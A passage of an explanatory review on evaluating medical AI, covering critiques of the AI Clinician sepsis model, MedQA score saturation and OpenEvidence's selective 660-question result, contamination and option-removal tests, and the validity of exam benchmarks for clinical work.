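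Komorowski and colleagues rejected that example because it was a single patient and came from a different model. Jeter's group had used only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, so their version provides little evidence of how the original would have treated anyone. However, Komorowski's team agreed that four-hour steps were coarse and said later versions might use shorter ones.

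The team gave a better defence of using survival as the only reward. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward the program for correcting blood pressure as well. The team replied that trials of different blood pressure targets in sepsis had found no difference in deaths, and that improving short-term readings can sometimes make survival worse.

More recent work supports the concern about time steps. In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) identified cases in MIMIC-IV in which a nurse or doctor changed an intensive care patient's insulin after a glucose reading, and grouped the data into fixed time steps. When both events fell in the same step, over 70% of the pairs appeared in the wrong order, with the insulin change before the glucose reading.

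They then trained programs on data from 30 virtual patients with diabetes and tested them on a simulator. Every program trained on four-hour steps did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions it had learned from. Scores estimated from the grouped records did not reveal this problem, because they were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results the programs achieved. The study did not cover sepsis, and the simulated decisions came at random times, which may have exaggerated the harm.

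*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that time steps of one or two hours gave the best overall results.

### Tests since 2018

Imperial College London, where the lead researchers worked, announced the AI Clinician in a news story by Wighton headlined *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. A few months later, the researchers replied to Jeter that the system was a proof of concept and "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients directly. The 2018 paper had also called for clinical trials.

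Few such trials have followed. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned treatment policies from records. Only three tested a policy in a trial with people, and at least one of those was on insulin for diabetes. Two used simulators, and the other 45 relied entirely on past data. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still uses MIMIC-III and 25 dose combinations, and explains that it does not test on live patients.

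*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on MIMIC-IV to study how clinicians respond to its advice, and warned that reliable measures of such systems "remain elusive". *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reported difficulties in moving the AI Clinician to emergency departments, where much of early sepsis treatment takes place.

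*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative recent test with doctors. It used a newer system, trained on 21,065 MIMIC-IV patients. For each new patient, the system finds the 100 most similar cases, groups them by treatment and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Like the AI Clinician, it can recommend the wrong treatment if the similar cases differ in ways the data do not capture.

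On 6,928 other MIMIC-IV patients, the model's estimated score, calculated by weighted importance sampling, was 2.97 points above the doctors'. In complex cases, such as patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, it was 2.98 points below the doctors'. The estimate for complex cases is uncertain enough to be consistent with no difference, but the drop from simpler cases was statistically significant.

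The researchers then asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose treatments for complex cases based on real MIMIC-IV patients. Five sepsis experts had already rated every option without seeing the model's advice. Each physician saw one of three types of advice and decided one case without any.

| Advice shown | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment | Expected rate if they had always followed the advice |
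|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three types of advice led to significantly better choices than no advice. A single recommendation came closest, and it did significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar but better treatment, which is why they did so much better than the advice itself. But seeing a recommendation also made physicians more likely to choose exactly that treatment, by about as much when the advice was poor as when it was good.

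The experiment measured agreement with experts, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers. It shows that doctors can improve on bad advice when they have time to think about a written case, but it cannot show whether the system would reduce deaths.

### Predicting a death and choosing a dose

A high vasopressor dose helps a model predict death whether the drug is harming the patient or the doctor gave it because the patient was already dying. A model that recommends doses has to distinguish between these two explanations. Palmer (2019), in *Critical Care*, found it difficult to tell whether the AI Clinician's tendency to recommend less fluid reflected a real effect of fluid or only an association.

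External validation is also less informative for treatment recommendations than for predictions. Testing a prediction model at a second hospital will often reveal that it relies on habits specific to the first. But doctors at almost any hospital give more drugs to sicker patients, so the AI Clinician could score well on eRI because of the same bias as in Boston. More records would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

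A randomised trial avoids the problem because it assigns treatments at random. Gottesman and colleagues suggest using records for more modest purposes, such as finding small changes to current practice that are worth exploring. Earlier use of vasopressors, which the AI Clinician favours, is one such change. In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which earlier use controlled shock more often than standard care did. That trial supports earlier use in general, but it did not test whether the AI Clinician can pick the right dose for each patient.

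## How did MedQA scores reach 100%, and what is wrong with the questions?

The best reported score on MedQA's English questions rose from 36.7% in 2020 to 100% in September 2026. Models passed 96% without anyone removing faulty questions, so most of the rise did not depend on removing them. OpenEvidence, an American company that makes an AI search tool for doctors, reached 100% by testing its Darwin model on only 660 of the 1,273 test questions. There is a good case for removing some questions, because they have missing information or a wrong answer in the key, but the way OpenEvidence chose which questions to keep raises scores.

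### From 36.7% to saturation

| System | Year | Score | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best textbook-search system in the MedQA paper | 2020 | 36.7% | 1,273 |
| Med-PaLM 2 (Google) | 2023 | 86.5% | 1,273 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) with Medprompt | 2023 | 90.2% | 1,273 |
| Med-Gemini (Google) | 2024 | 91.1% | 1,273 |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 2024 | 96.5% | 2,000, mostly or partly from outside the test set |
| Darwin (OpenEvidence) | 2026 | 100% | 660 |

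The scores from 2020 to 2024 are old and are weak evidence about the models that doctors or patients use today. The 2020 systems relied on textbook searches, and the later ones are LLMs. Med-PaLM 2 succeeded Med-PaLM, Google's first medical LLM, and Medprompt is an elaborate way of prompting a general-purpose LLM with exam questions.

*Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (Saab, Tu and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google gained the next point. The team trained Med-Gemini, a medical version of Gemini, on MedQA's training questions. The model wrote out its reasoning for each question, the team discarded any reasoning that led to a wrong answer, and the model trained on the rest. Repeating this until the score stopped improving added 3.2 points.

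Med-Gemini answered each question several times. If the answers varied too much, it wrote three web searches to resolve the disagreement, read the results and tried again. Four rounds of this raised the score from 87.2% to 91.1%. MedQA's questions are free to read online, so a web search could in principle find the question and its answer. Med-Gemini's final lead over GPT-4 with Medprompt was 0.9 points, or about 11 questions, which could easily be due to chance.

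The table mixes results from different testers and methods. Vals AI's *MedQA* (2026) ranks 95 models and is more consistent because one evaluator tested them all. In that ranking, GPT-3.5 scored 58.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 82.0%, GPT-4o 88.2% and o1 96.5%.

These scores are not comparable with Med-Gemini's because Vals AI used 2,000 questions drawn at random from MedQA. The English test set has only 1,273, so at least 727 must have come from the parts that developers are free to train on. Vals AI also tested whether adding racial stereotypes to the questions changed the models' answers. The top-ranked model, o1, did significantly worse on the altered questions for all five racial groups.

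Cohere's Command R+ scored 2.65% in the ranking, while blind guessing would give about 25%. Vals AI says the model had trouble giving its answers in the required format and occasionally left out the letter of its chosen option. Vals AI staff wrote a script to read other answer formats and checked the remaining answers by hand, but the published score is still far too low to measure the model's medical knowledge.

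Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores have saturated. In its last update, in April 2026, the top eight models were within half a point of each other, or about ten questions in 2,000, which is less than the margin of error. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, still scored higher than the company's much newer GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.2 scored about two points below GPT-5.1. Vals AI says almost all recent models score above 95%, but only 13 of the 95 models do, and several models from 2026 do not. Still, newer and stronger models often score lower than older ones, so the test is no longer much use for comparing them.

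### What is wrong with the questions

Some MedQA questions refer to missing information. The dataset contains only text, so a question about an X-ray or a graph may lack the image, and other questions lack laboratory results.

A question can lack a detail and still have a fairly clear answer. In one question that Saab and colleagues print, a 20-year-old woman has always had heavy periods and bruised easily, and her mother bruises easily too. Her blood took 43 seconds to clot in a laboratory test, but the question gives no normal range. The web page that Med-Gemini found gives a normal range of 30 to 40 seconds for one version of the test and 60 to 70 for another, so 43 could be slow or fast. Either way, the answer is fairly clearly von Willebrand disease, an inherited bleeding disorder, because two of the other options cause clots instead of bleeding and the third, haemophilia A, mostly affects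 men.

Vals AI cites another question in which the missing normal range could change the answer. A 71-year-old woman has been tired for eight months, and her alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme found in the liver and bones, is 100 units per litre. The recorded answer is to measure a second enzyme, which helps show whether a high level of the first comes from the liver. That answer makes sense only if 100 is high, but many laboratories would call it normal.

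The model in Vals AI's example did call the level normal and chose a vitamin D test instead, which Vals AI marked wrong. Vals AI had added a description of the woman as Black and apparently hostile, and presents the mistake as a case of racial bias. Bias is probably part of the explanation, since the model mentioned her skin pigmentation and supposed diet. But a model without that bias could also have read the level as normal and rejected the recorded answer.

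The answer key can also be wrong, either by mistake or because medical advice has changed since the question was written. Some questions have more than one defensible answer. Most MedQA questions ask for the "best", "most likely" or "most appropriate" option, and doctors can reasonably disagree about the best next step for a patient.

### Eighteen doctors check the test

Saab and colleagues recruited 18 primary care physicians in the United States to check all 1,273 test questions. At least three physicians reviewed each question independently.

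Each doctor first saw the question and its four options without the recorded answer. The doctor chose any number of options, including none, and said whether any information was missing and whether having it might change their answer. Then the doctor saw the recorded answer and could revise their own. The team counted the recorded answer as wrong if the doctor's final answer left it out, and the question as ambiguous if the final answer included more than one option.

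The doctors often disagreed, so the team needed a rule for when to remove a question. For each question, they drew a committee of three at random from its reviewers, allowing repeats. The unanimous rule required all three members to report the fault, while the majority rule required at least two. The team repeated the draw 1,000 times and averaged the results.

For a question with exactly three reviewers, the chance of removal works out as follows.

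| Reviewers who reported a fault | Unanimous rule | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 4% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 | 30% | 74% |
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |

The unanimous rule is therefore slightly less strict than it sounds, and the majority rule sometimes removes a question that only one doctor objected to.

Under the unanimous rule, 3.8% of the questions (about 48) had missing information, 2.9% (about 37) had a wrong answer key and 0.7% (about 9) were ambiguous. Removing those with missing information or a wrong key raised Med-Gemini's score from 91.1% to 91.8%. The majority rule removed up to 20.9% of the test, or about 266 questions, and raised the score to 92.9%. Removing questions with wrong keys changed the score most, while removing questions for missing information or ambiguity did not change it significantly.

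Saab and colleagues say that a disproportionate number of Med-Gemini's mistakes were on the faulty questions, and their figures support this. The model got about 113 of the 1,273 questions wrong. The unanimous rule removed about 85 questions, and the model had missed about 16 of them, or nearly a fifth, compared with 9% of the whole test. But about 97 errors remained on questions that the doctors had accepted, and about 70 remained even under the majority rule, so bad questions explained only a minority of this leading model's mistakes in 2024.

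A current model that scored 96.5% on the full test would make about 45 errors, fewer than the roughly 94 questions that the doctors rejected under the unanimous rule. If 37 answer keys really are wrong, a model that always gave the medically correct answer would score about 97%. A model could score higher only by matching some of the wrong keys.

The true number of wrong keys could be higher or lower than the study's estimate. Before the doctors saw the key, their answers to the same question overlapped by only about 50% on average, and afterwards by about 75%. Some doctors had presumably remembered something wrongly and corrected themselves, but others may have deferred to the key, in which case more keys are wrong than the study found. But the reviewers were primary care doctors judging questions from many specialties, and the team did not tell them to look anything up, so they may have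 rejected some keys that a specialist would accept.

### Darwin's 660 questions

OpenEvidence announced Darwin in September 2026. The company says 1.12 million verified US clinicians use its products, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*. Most of them cannot use Darwin, which is open only to approved partners and researchers. The company released three other models for ordinary users at the same time, but the perfect score is Darwin's.

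In August 2025 the company had already announced a perfect score on the USMLE itself, as Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE as company launches free explanation model* reported. That claim was separate from the MedQA result.

OpenEvidence removed questions from MedQA in two rounds, first excluding some and then reviewing again every question that any of the tested models had missed, which left 660. Press coverage mostly left this out. Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, described the result to hospital managers as the first 100% on MedQA, and Fierce Healthcare reported the perfect score without mentioning that any questions had been removed. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models* gives the number but says that Darwin "answered all 660 questions correctly", which reads as if MedQA had only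 660.

TechTarget also gives the scores of three rival models on the same questions.

| Model | Score | Errors in 660 |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin | 100% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 99.7% | 2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 99.2% | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 99.1% | 6 |

A difference of two questions is not enough to show that Darwin is better than Fable 5. If the models were equally good and disagreed on two questions, Darwin would be right on both one time in four. The same calculation gives one in 32 for Gemini's five errors and one in 64 for GPT-5.6 Sol's six. The last two results would be fair evidence that Darwin is better at such questions if the choice of questions had not depended on the models' answers.

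OpenEvidence left out 613 questions, or 48% of the test set. The doctors in Google's study rejected at most 20.9%, even under the looser rule. A model could get all of the remaining 660 questions right and still have a much more ordinary score on the whole test. In a study run in September 2026 on all 1,273 questions, the best score was 94.7%, although it tested other models. A model with that score misses 67 questions, and if all 67 were among the 613 that OpenEvidence removed, it would get 100% on the rest. It would have missed 11% of the removed questions, which is a smaller share than Med-Gemini missed of the questions that the doctors in Google's study rejected.

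### Why checking only the missed questions raises the score

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. A model gets 40 of the 950 sound questions wrong. On the 50 faulty ones, it matches the wrong key 20 times and is marked wrong 30 times. In total, 70 of its answers are marked wrong, so it scores 93.0%. Its score on the sound questions alone, which is what the test is supposed to measure, is 95.8%.

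Suppose that reviewers catch every wrong answer key but also reject one in five sound questions as arguable. The result then depends on which questions they review.

| Questions reviewed | Questions left | Errors left | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70 | 93.0% |
| All 1,000 | 760 | 32 | 95.8% |
| Only the 70 that the model missed | 962 | 32 | 96.7% |

Reviewers who check every question remove right and wrong answers at the same rate, so their strictness doesn't distort the score. If they check only the questions the model missed, they can remove only errors, so removing a borderline question always raises the model's score. The 20 marks it gained by agreeing with a wrong answer key also stay in. If the reviewers objected to every question the model missed, it would score 100% however little it knew.

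OpenEvidence reviewed the questions that any of the models had missed, which is fairer than reviewing only Darwin's errors because the rivals could benefit too. But all four scores would still tend to rise. Only the rivals have errors left, so either Darwin had none when the second review began, or the review removed every question Darwin had missed. Darwin's final score is the same either way, and only its score before the second review could show which happened.

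Benchmark makers should still remove bad questions. A wrong answer key takes a mark from a model that answers correctly and gives one to a model that repeats the mistake, and these marks can decide the ranking among the best models. Other medical benchmarks have worse keys than MedQA. MedCalc-Bench tests whether models can calculate common clinical scores, and its makers used older LLMs to produce the answers. According to *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), at least 27% of MedCalc-Bench's test answers are probably wrong or impossible to calculate, which makes models look less accurate than they are.

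The bias comes from letting a model's answers decide which questions to check. Google's team avoided it by having doctors check every question and answer it before seeing the key. The doctors took an average of 255 seconds per question, so with three reviews per question, the reviews took at least 270 hours in total, or about 15 hours per doctor.

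## Do models reason through exam questions, recognise the answer or remember it?

Models get many MedQA questions right only when they can see the options. When researchers removed the options in September 2026, the average score of twelve models on the English test set fell from 88.0% to 59.3%. The fall probably overstates how much the models depend on the options, because some exam questions make little sense without them. Memory of the questions seems to matter less. There is little sign that models can recite exam questions, and other models have scored up to 94.8% on exams held after their release.

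### Three ways to get the mark

A model could answer the MedQA question about the young man with pain on urinating in three ways. It could reason that recent unprotected sex, white blood cells in the urine and a negative culture suggest an infection that ordinary cultures miss, probably chlamydia. It could recognise chlamydia as the only option that commonly causes these symptoms, even if it could not have named chlamydia without seeing the options. Or it could remember the answer, because MedQA is public and its questions and answers may be in the model's training data. This problem is called contamination.

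The model gets the same mark each time, so researchers have to change the test to tell these apart.

| How the model got the mark | Test | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| It worked out or knew the answer | Ask the same question without options | The score stays high |
| It recognised the answer | Ask without options, or ask about something no model could know | The score falls without options, or beats guessing on the unknown subject |
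| It remembered the question | Ask the model to reproduce hidden text, or use questions newer than the model | The model reproduces the text, or scores much lower on the new questions |

None of these tests separates reasoning from knowledge. A model that writes "chlamydia" without seeing the options may have reasoned from the findings, or may have learned that such descriptions usually go with that answer. Experienced doctors often rely on recognising patterns too.

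### Removing the options

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested fourteen models on 3,076 questions from four benchmarks. These were MedQA; MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams; PubMedQA, which asks yes-no-maybe questions about research abstracts; and MedBullets, a set of practice cases for the USMLE. Their main analysis covers twelve of the models, a smaller and a larger one from each of six developers.

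The test without options excluded PubMedQA because its answers are always yes, no or maybe, which left 2,576 questions. Each model answered in its own words, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, which was not being tested, judged whether the answer matched the recorded one. The average score fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and every model lost at least 23.9 points. The fall on MedQA alone was slightly smaller.

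| Model | MedQA with options | MedQA without options | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94.7% | 76.5% | 18.2 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 94.7% | 70.2% | 24.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94.4% | 69.1% | 25.3 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 88.8% | 65.6% | 23.2 |
| MedGemma 27B | 92.0% | 56.1% | 35.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 91.9% | 55.2% | 36.7 |
| MedGemma 4B | 85.5% | 43.1% | 42.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5% | 35.1% | 32.4 |
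| Average of all twelve | 88.0% | 59.3% | 28.7 |

Lucky guesses explain only part of the difference. A model that knew 59.3% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 69%. To reach 88.0%, it would have to get about 70% of the remaining questions right, compared with 25% by guessing. The models are therefore using the options to rule out wrong answers or recognise the right one. Both take some medical knowledge, such as knowing enough about lupus to reject it, but they are easier than producing the diagnosis.

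The test without options is also harder than it should be. Nananukul and Kejriwal used every question instead of selecting those that make sense alone, and many exam questions need their options to make clear what the examiner wants. One MedMCQA question asks for "the true statement" about a type of milk tooth, which nobody could answer without a list of statements. When a MedQA question asks for the best next step, a doctor might reasonably suggest something that was not among the options. The judge compared each answer with the single recorded one, so it probably marked some sensible answers wrong.

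The models also wrote much less without the options. MedGemma 27B used about 1,600 tokens per question with options, prompt and reply combined, and about 180 without, which leaves room for an answer but hardly any reasoning. The two versions of MedGemma and Qwen 3.5 9B cut their text to about a tenth and had the largest falls in accuracy across the 2,576 questions (36.8 to 40.0 points). Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that medically trained models such as MedGemma rely more on the options. The shorter replies are at least as good an explanation, since Qwen 3.5 9B is a general model. But they cannot explain the whole effect, because Qwen 3.7 Plus kept about three quarters of its text and still lost 28.9 points.

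The judge seems to have been accurate. It accepted all 3,892 answers that repeated the correct option word for word and rejected all 482 that repeated a wrong one. A veterinarian reviewed 50 of its verdicts, agreed with 49 and called the other borderline. These checks show that the judge could tell whether an answer matched the key, but not how many of the answers that differed from the key were medically acceptable.

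Removing the options also reveals differences between models that MedQA scores hide. Qwen 3.5 9B is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. It scored only 2.8 points below the larger Qwen 3.7 Plus on MedQA with the options, but 15.0 points below without them. Some of that gap may come from its much shorter replies, but a hospital choosing a small model based on its MedQA score could easily overestimate it.

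### Looking for remembered questions

Nananukul and Kejriwal next showed the models only the answer options and had each model write the question that went with them. The judge decided whether the new question had the same meaning as the original. On MedQA, success rates ranged from 9.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 30.3% for Qwen 3.7 Plus. Across the three benchmarks, the two strongest models recreated about one question in four.

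Memory is probably not the main source of the models' scores, because they also did well on the questions they could not rebuild. With the options visible, they correctly answered an average of 88.4% of the questions they could rebuild and 81.0% of the others. These figures pool the three benchmarks, and the paper does not give separate figures for MedQA. The rebuilt questions still look like evidence of some memorisation, especially since the models that rebuilt the most tended to have the highest scores.

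Each model failed to rebuild between 73% and 91% of the questions. The models' average score on all the questions was 82.3%, only 1.3 points higher than on the questions they could not rebuild. So even if the whole advantage on the rebuilt questions came from memory, it would account for very little of the overall score.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that a model has not memorised a question it fails to rebuild. Four drug names are a weak cue for a long case history, and a model that cannot rebuild the case from them might still recall the answer when it sees the full case. Nananukul and Kejriwal acknowledge that a failed attempt does not prove that the question was new to the model.

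A model can also rebuild a question it has never seen. If all four options are antidotes, for example, the question is probably about a poisoned patient. Two separate runs of another model, Claude Opus 5.5, checked 120 of the successful attempts, and both judged that 107 could be worked out from the options and ordinary textbook knowledge. Neither found an attempt that reproduced a distinctive detail of the original. The absence of such details is only limited evidence against memorisation, because the instructions told the models to keep the question short and not to invent details about the patient.

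The 7.4-point advantage on questions that models could rebuild may have little to do with memory either, because questions that are easy to answer are also easier to rebuild. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question, those that could rebuild it were not significantly more likely to answer it correctly.

They also tested directly for memorised wording by giving each model the first half of each of 180 questions, 70 of them from MedQA, and asking it to write the rest. One version of the prompt named the benchmark, which should help a model that has stored the text, but it made almost no difference. Out of 2,160 attempts with each prompt, 10 were close to word for word when the prompt named the benchmark, and 4 when it did not.

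Studies of other models and benchmarks have found clearer signs of memorisation. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite a study in which GPT-4 exactly reproduced a hidden wrong option 57% of the time on MMLU, a general exam benchmark. Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on MedQA's training questions memorised some of them. The evidence against memorisation therefore applies to these twelve models, not to every system with a high MedQA score.

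### Exams that are newer than the models

New questions provide a simpler test, because a model cannot remember an exam written after its training. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026) used Spain's January 2026 entrance exams for specialist training in medicine, nursing, psychology and pharmacy. They tested GPT-5.2 and three Claude 4.5 models, all released in 2025, with different prompts and settings. The best of the twelve combinations answered 795 of 839 questions correctly, or 94.8%.

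Unless the exams reused many old questions, memory cannot explain that score, so a model can do very well on a medical exam without having seen the questions. Models may still remember MedQA, which is older and has had years to spread across the web.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) used a quiz designed to detect whether a model had seen a question before, with 200 questions each from the 2015, 2020 and 2026 exams. If the models had memorised the older exams, estimated contamination should have been clearly lower for 2026, but it was not. For Llama 3.3 70B, the estimate was 17.5% to 18.0% for 2015 and 13.5% to 18.0% for 2026.

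Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, so it could not have trained on the 2026 exam. Most of the apparent contamination for that year must be error in the method, and the similar figure for 2015 could be error too. An estimate of 15% from such a quiz is not good evidence that a model has seen 15% of the questions.

### Changing the questions

Lasik and colleagues also rewrote the Polish exams to make the options less useful. They started with 38,431 questions, including some official English versions, for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory specialists, and changed about two thirds of them. They then tested 21 models.

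| Change to the question | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Remove combined options such as "C and D are correct" | Choose every correct answer |
| Remove options that each listed a group of statements | Give the full set of correct statements |
| Replace the correct option with "None of the answers is correct" | Notice that all the remaining options are wrong |
| Remove all the options | Write the answer |

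The best model, Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% after the changes that kept a fixed answer key. It lost 28.5 points on the English exams and 31.0 on the Polish ones. Some models lost more, including MedGemma 27B, which fell by 52.0 points on the English exams.

Much of the fall in scores may come from stricter marking. Where several answers or statements were correct, a model got the mark only if it chose the exact set. A model that judges each of five statements correctly 90% of the time, with independent mistakes, will get all five right only 59% of the time. With the original options, it could often find the right group from two or three statements it was sure of. The stricter question tests more knowledge, so a lower score on it does not mean the original score was false.

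The "none" questions have a different weakness: "None of the answers is correct" is always the right choice, so a model that picks it every time would score 100%. MediPhi-Instruct, a small medical model, improved by 3.8 points on the altered Polish exams, and Lasik and colleagues traced the gain to its preference for this option. A fairer test would include questions where "none" appears but is wrong. Examiners also often ask for the best of the available treatments. With the best one removed, the second best may still be a reasonable choice, and a model that picks it has not necessarily misunderstood the medicine.

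For the version without options, Lasik and colleagues used only questions that seemed answerable from the text alone, which avoids some of the problems with the MedQA experiment. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 63.1% across the exams, and no medical model reached 47%. DeepSeek V4 Pro judged the answers. On 743 answers that medical experts also judged, DeepSeek accepted 270 and the experts accepted 220, so the published scores are probably somewhat too high. The selection also let through some invalid questions, which led the experts to set aside 167 of the 1,200 items they received.

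Changing the instructions can affect a model's score as much as changing the question. An earlier version of the Polish benchmark included a sample answer in the prompt, and models tended to repeat its letter. Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and, where possible, restricted the models to valid answers. The old prompt had badly underrated the medical model Meditron3-70B, whose average score on the unaltered exams rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, while that of Llama 3.3 70B fell by 0.6 points.

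Altering exam questions can also make them less like medical practice. According to *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, a 2026 review, the data in such tests do not always match routine clinical data. A doctor never has to choose "none of the answers is correct", but does have to notice when the first few diagnoses that come to mind are all wrong. The "none" questions test a similar skill in an artificial form. Replacing a drug's brand name with its generic name is more realistic, since doctors use both. Griot, Vanderdonckt and colleagues (2025), in *Pattern Recognition or Medical Knowledge*, cite a study in which such changes lowered scores by up to 10%.

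### Questions about an organ that does not exist

Griot and colleagues devised a test of exam technique that doesn't depend on medical knowledge. A physician invented an organ called the Glianorex and wrote a short account of its anatomy, hormones and diseases. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each expanded this account into a textbook of about 35,000 words, then wrote exam questions from it. The test has 488 four-option questions in English, with French translations.

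The models had no access to the textbooks, and their training data could not have covered the fictional Glianorex. A model that relied only on knowledge should therefore have scored about 25%, the rate expected from guessing. The models averaged 63.8%. Two physicians each scored 27% on a sample of 100 English questions.

Griot and colleagues examined one model's explanations and concluded that it often relied on superficial cues in the options, test-taking strategies and invented medical reasoning. Invented reasoning is especially misleading, because a reader might take a fluent explanation of a disease of the fictional Glianorex as proof that the model understood the case. A model's explanation for a MedQA answer is therefore weak evidence of how it reached that answer.

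The result probably exaggerates the effect on MedQA. Language models wrote the Glianorex questions and may have left patterns that other language models can easily detect, such as correct options that are more detailed than the wrong ones. Two physicians gave the questions an average rating of 6.9 out of 7, but people could miss such patterns. Most of the models tested were from 2023 and 2024, so the 63.8% doesn't indicate what current models would score.

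Training on exam questions may teach this technique as well as medicine. Griot and colleagues point out that Meerkat, a small model, improved by 18.6% on medical benchmarks after training on synthetic exam questions. Meditron-7B improved by only 4% after training on a much larger collection of clinical text. The comparison is rough because the two models had different starting points, but it suggests that developers who want a high MedQA score may do better to train on questions than on medical literature.

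### Human candidates use the options too

Medical students also rule out unlikely options, and examiners set pass marks for people who can see the options. So it is fair to compare a model's score with a human score when both had them. Nananukul and Kejriwal take their expert score on MedQA, 87%, from earlier research, and all six of their larger models beat it. They did not test doctors on the questions without options, where doctors' scores would surely fall too. Without that comparison, we cannot tell from the 28.7-point fall whether models depend on the options more than people do.

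The Glianorex experiment gives some reason to think that models can recognise the right answer without knowing the subject. The models scored about 39 points above chance on a subject they knew nothing about, while the physicians scored 2 points above. But only two physicians took part, and they reported resorting to guessing. Candidates who had practised exam technique might have done better.

Someone who passes a medical licensing exam has usually spent years in medical school and has examined patients, so the exam only has to sample what they know. A model can pass without either, so the exam has less construct validity for models, meaning that it is less certain to measure the ability people take it to measure.

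The Spanish exams can be used to check whether the same questions are hard for people and models. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón compared the share of candidates who got each question right with the share of their twelve model set-ups that did. The correlation was 0.40, where 1 would mean that the questions had the same order of difficulty for people and models and 0 would mean that the two orders were unrelated.

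Part of the mismatch comes from the models' high scores. All twelve set-ups answered 668 of the 828 questions correctly, which left little variation to compare. The researchers allowed for this by simulating models that were better than people by the same amount on every question. The simulated correlation was 0.63, clearly higher than the real one. The models therefore do not behave like very strong human candidates, although the comparison covered a single year's exams and each set-up answered them only once.

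The odds that a model would answer correctly were about a third as high on questions with images as on other questions, even when the model could see the image. MedQA has no images, so testing on it would not reveal this weakness.

People who answer the hardest exam questions correctly can usually answer the easy ones too. It is riskier to assume this of models, which may fail questions that most candidates find easy.

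## Does a high exam score predict good work on clinical tasks?

A high exam score predicts good clinical work only moderately well. In studies published up to January 2025, models with higher MedQA scores usually did better on other medical tasks. The link was strong for exam-like tasks but weak for tasks such as finding facts in clinical text. An exam score is also a poor guide to the actual score a model will get on clinical tasks. In 2026, the best models scored 45% on one set of tasks built from clinical text and 88% on another. Much of that difference probably comes from how people built and marked the tests.

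Models may be good at clinical work even if exam scores are weak evidence of it. A 2024 model given the notes of real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, the hospital that supplied MIMIC's data, made the right diagnosis more often than two physicians who read the same notes.

### Testing the test

Psychologists cannot measure depression directly, so they use questionnaires, and since the 1950s they have had methods for checking whether the scores reflect depression. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that medical benchmarks need the same checks, because "medical knowledge" and "diagnostic reasoning" are just as hard to observe directly.

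| Kind of evidence | For a depression questionnaire | For MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion validity | High scores go with a psychiatrist's diagnosis of depression | Models that answer a question correctly also decide correctly for real patients with the same problem |
| Content validity | The questions cover all the recognised symptoms | The questions cover the conditions and decisions that doctors meet in practice |
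| Construct validity, in the narrow sense | Scores agree with other measures of depression and not with measures of something else | Models come in the same order on MedQA and on real cases |

Psychologists now generally use "construct validity" for all of this evidence together.

Exam researchers have studied a similar question in doctors, for example by comparing their USMLE scores with their later careers. Alaa and colleagues see no compelling reason to assume that the exam serves the same purpose for a model. Yet they found that 60% of the 100 most cited papers on medical LLMs from the previous five years tested models on public benchmarks built from medical exams, most often MedQA.

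They then tried the checks on MedQA. They took the questions whose correct answer was a drug or a diagnosis and matched each one to ten patients at a large academic hospital. A patient matched if a doctor had written the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan of a progress note. Seven models answered both the exam questions and the real cases. The real cases had no answer options.

| Model | MedQA | Real cases | Real cases matched to questions the model got right |
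|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

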